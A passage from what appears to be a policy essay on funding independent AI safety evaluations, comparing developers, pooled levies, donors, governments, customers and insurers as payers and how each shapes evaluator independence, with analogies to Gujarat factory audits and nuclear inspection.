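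Rotation also discards what evaluators have learned. If an embedded team needs two months to learn a company's systems, it loses a sixth of its time when it moves every year, and about 6% when it moves every three years. Losing 6% seems reasonable in exchange for a fresh view, provided that someone other than the developer chooses the replacement.

A trial of random assignment for AI evaluators would take more than seven years if 20 models were released a year and each received five evaluations. The trial would need roughly 740 evaluations to detect the difference described earlier, between flagging 17% and 10% of models. Testing evaluators on planted flaws would give an answer sooner.

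### What the test is worth to each payer

For random assignment to work as it did in Gujarat, someone other than the developer has to control the money. The possible payers differ in whose losses they count. The table applies this difference to the imperfect $2 million test from the worked example.

| Payer | Who chooses the evaluator | Value of the test to the payer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | $15 million |
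| Fund or donor acting for the public | The fund or donor, if the developer grants access | $175 million, if the developer acts on the result |
| Government that can stop the release | The government | $35 million |
| Customers | A customer or group of customers | Their own expected losses avoided |
| Insurer covering the first $50 million of losses | The insurer | $4 million |

A payer can spend less on a test than the test is worth to it, but that value affects how thorough a test it will order. Catching 90% of flaws instead of 80% is worth another $3 million to the developer and $23 million to society. If the improvement costs $10 million, the developer won't pay for it, and a fund acting for the public should buy it.

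### Pooled funds and levies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimated this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and compare these sums to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

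Contributions from five companies would total $50 million to $250 million. Five evaluations for each of 20 releases, at $2 million per evaluation, would cost $200 million, so the proposal is on roughly the right scale. Because contributions depend on investment, income would grow with the industry, but contributions would not track risk. A developer that rents its computing might also pay little despite having a very capable model, though counting spending on rented computing would largely fix this.

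The main danger of a voluntary fund is that a large contributor could leave. If four companies gave $10 million each and a fifth gave $50 million, the fifth would provide 56% of the budget. The fund's managers would know that a harsh evaluation of that company might cost the fund more than half its income. A compulsory levy would remove this threat and make reluctant companies pay too.

Levies already fund inspections in other industries. Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded AI evaluators borrows from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, so a plant can't replace a strict inspector by paying someone else.

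Companies that pay a levy can still gain influence as a group. American drug companies pay fees for the review of new medicines, and the Food and Drug Administration negotiates its review deadlines with them every five years. An AI fund could similarly come under pressure to favour quick or narrow tests. Koivula and Tlaie want industry, academia and non-profits to help develop the fund's requirements, and suggest the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, provide the initial funding. Developers have technical knowledge the fund needs, but they shouldn't have a majority on the body that selects tests or evaluators.

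Evaluators would also come to depend on the fund. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would provide both accreditation and funding. This would be convenient, but an evaluator that fell out with the clearinghouse could lose both at once, so separate bodies would be safer.

The Gujarat experiment offers limited guidance on these questions because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. It is good evidence for having someone other than the factory pay the auditor, but it doesn't show how a fund would behave if factories paid for it and tried to influence it.

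When Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, it acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc reported that Anthropic prefers pooled or government funding. That preference carries some weight because such funding would reduce Anthropic's control over its evaluators, but Anthropic would also benefit if competitors or taxpayers shared the cost. It could adopt part of the idea without waiting for competitors or governments, by giving the money to an independent body and letting that body choose the evaluators.

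### Philanthropy

Donors can pay for tests that benefit other people, so without new laws they are the payers most likely to consider a test's full social value. Koivula and Tlaie nevertheless consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. METR, a well-known evaluator, raised $71 million in commitments over six months, which is more than Koivula and Tlaie would ask any single company to pay. Newer or less fashionable organisations may struggle to do the same.

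Some of this money depends on the success of the companies under evaluation. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the OpenAI incident, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan adds that the next wave of donations, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies going public.

Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of a developer's shares and plans to give half of it to evaluators. A finding that lowers the share price by 10% would reduce that gift by $50 million. Donors can reduce this conflict of interest by selling the shares first and committing the cash for several years, which would also protect evaluators' funding from a market crash.

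Reliance on a few donors can also leave evaluators with similar views. Bak-Coleman argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and often prioritizes existential risks. One METR board member was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Evaluators with the same assumptions may miss the same risk, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

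The ties also affect whom an evaluation can persuade. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism. Even if the criticism is unfair, a sound report does less good if the people who need to act on it distrust whoever paid for it. Funding from donors with different priorities would help, as would a rule that donors have no say over individual findings, but the developer would still control access to the system.

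### Government evaluators

A government can pay for evaluations from taxes and, if the law allows it, require developers to cooperate. Its staff may also have classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that a private evaluator lacks. Government funding has been modest so far. The European AI Office's €9.08 million tender is about what Koivula and Tlaie's proposal would collect each year from one company at the lower end of its range.

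Government evaluators don't depend on developers' fees, but they have other reasons to bias their results. A government that wants its AI industry to beat foreign competitors, or that already uses a model in its own agencies, may not welcome evidence that the model is unsafe. A government in a dispute with a developer may be too keen to find fault. Fixed budgets, published methods and a legal right to publish results would give evaluators some protection from pressure by ministers.

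Gujarat's experience suggests that public inspectors aren't always better than private ones, and that the choice between them matters less than who picks the evaluator and whether anyone checks the results. The state's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to have failed. The private audits then became so unreliable that the regulator gave most of them only a cursory review. Private auditors did much better once other engineers checked their work and they no longer depended on the factories.

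No one appears to have run a controlled comparison of public and private AI evaluators, though both could be tested on the same planted flaws. Until someone does, it is sensible to use both and have public evaluators check a sample of the private evaluators' work.

### Customers

Evidence from credit ratings suggests that having customers pay for evaluations can reduce leniency. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as one would expect if the companies' fees encouraged leniency.

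Sharing the cost of an evaluation is difficult. If a $2 million evaluation would benefit 1,000 businesses by $10,000 each, it is worth $10 million to them together, but no single business would pay for it alone. Each would rather read a report that others had bought. A trade association could collect the money through its membership fees, or a large public buyer could pay and let smaller ones use the report.

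Customers can test a released model through its ordinary interface, so they depend less on the developer's permission than evaluators who need early access. But these tests happen only after release, and the interface may hide the evidence needed to judge safeguards or internal use.

Customers who pay for evaluations have their own biases. A business that has built its products around a model may not want it withdrawn. Most customers will pay to learn whether a model leaks their data or makes costly mistakes, but they have little financial reason to test whether it could help a stranger make a weapon.

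### Insurers

Insurers seem to have good reason to want accurate audits, since they pay when a risk turns out worse than expected. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers offer lower premiums to developers that undergo credible evaluations. They accept that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because one failure could cause losses around the world, and they think the idea needs clear liability laws to work.

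*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) shows why an insurer might not want to audit the firm it covers. In the model, a professional firm that uses AI, such as a radiology group, wants to show that its staff can still catch the AI's mistakes. The firm promises compensation for errors that slip through, and an insurer covers part of that promise. The insurer can audit the firm with any precision from 0 to 1, and more precise audits cost more. When the insurer acts alone, it always chooses a precision of 0.

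For example, suppose skilled firms each cost the insurer an expected $100,000 a year in claims, and unskilled firms would cost $300,000. The insurer charges everyone $200,000, and only skilled firms buy, so it makes $100,000 on each. An accurate audit would show that these firms deserve a lower premium, so the insurer would pay for the audit and lose the overcharge. If it already charges skilled firms a price based on their own record, an audit would cost money without changing its income.

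Audits can still benefit everyone taken together. In Bauer's numerical example, the precision that is best for the insurer and the firm jointly is 0.065, which rises to 0.080 when clients' gains are counted. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of real markets. Bauer also finds that if the insurer doesn't audit, a larger policy doesn't make a firm's guarantee any better at distinguishing skilled firms from unskilled ones. The public therefore learns little from a developer advertising a large insurance policy unless the insurer has examined the developer's models.

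The setting differs from AI safety evaluation. The model is about human skill, which is fixed before the insurer's audit, so the audit can't prevent the losses the insurer covers. The premium also follows a set formula. The main version of the model assumes that the insurer can't turn firms away, but an insurer of AI developers could refuse to cover a flagged AI model, and the developer might then repair it or hold it back.

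In the worked example, the test catches a flaw 8% of the time. An insurer responsible for the first $50 million of losses would avoid an expected $4 million in claims by requiring the test and refusing to cover flagged models, so it would pay $2 million for the test. With a $10 million limit, the saving falls to $800,000 and the insurer would skip the test. The break-even limit is $25 million. Bauer reports that AI liability policies introduced in 2025 and 2026 have limits in the eight figures, so only some would justify the test. General liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI began to appear in January 2026, and an insurer would have no reason to pay for the test under those.

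Bauer's result therefore shows that insurers do not always want accurate audits, though they may want them where an audit can prevent claims. Even then, they consider only the losses they cover. Most of the $2 billion in harm to others in the worked example would be above the limit of any of these policies, so insurers would probably favour tests for problems that cause frequent, moderate claims over tests for rare catastrophes.

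Insurance also doesn't fully remove the developer's leverage, because the developer chooses its insurer and may prefer one that accepts a cheap evaluation. An insurer that expects the resulting claims soon has a reason to refuse such an evaluation, but one that covers a rare disaster could collect premiums for many years before its leniency leads to a claim. A law requiring developers to carry insurance would solve this only if it also set a high minimum coverage limit and required the insurer to use an evaluator that the developer had no part in choosing.
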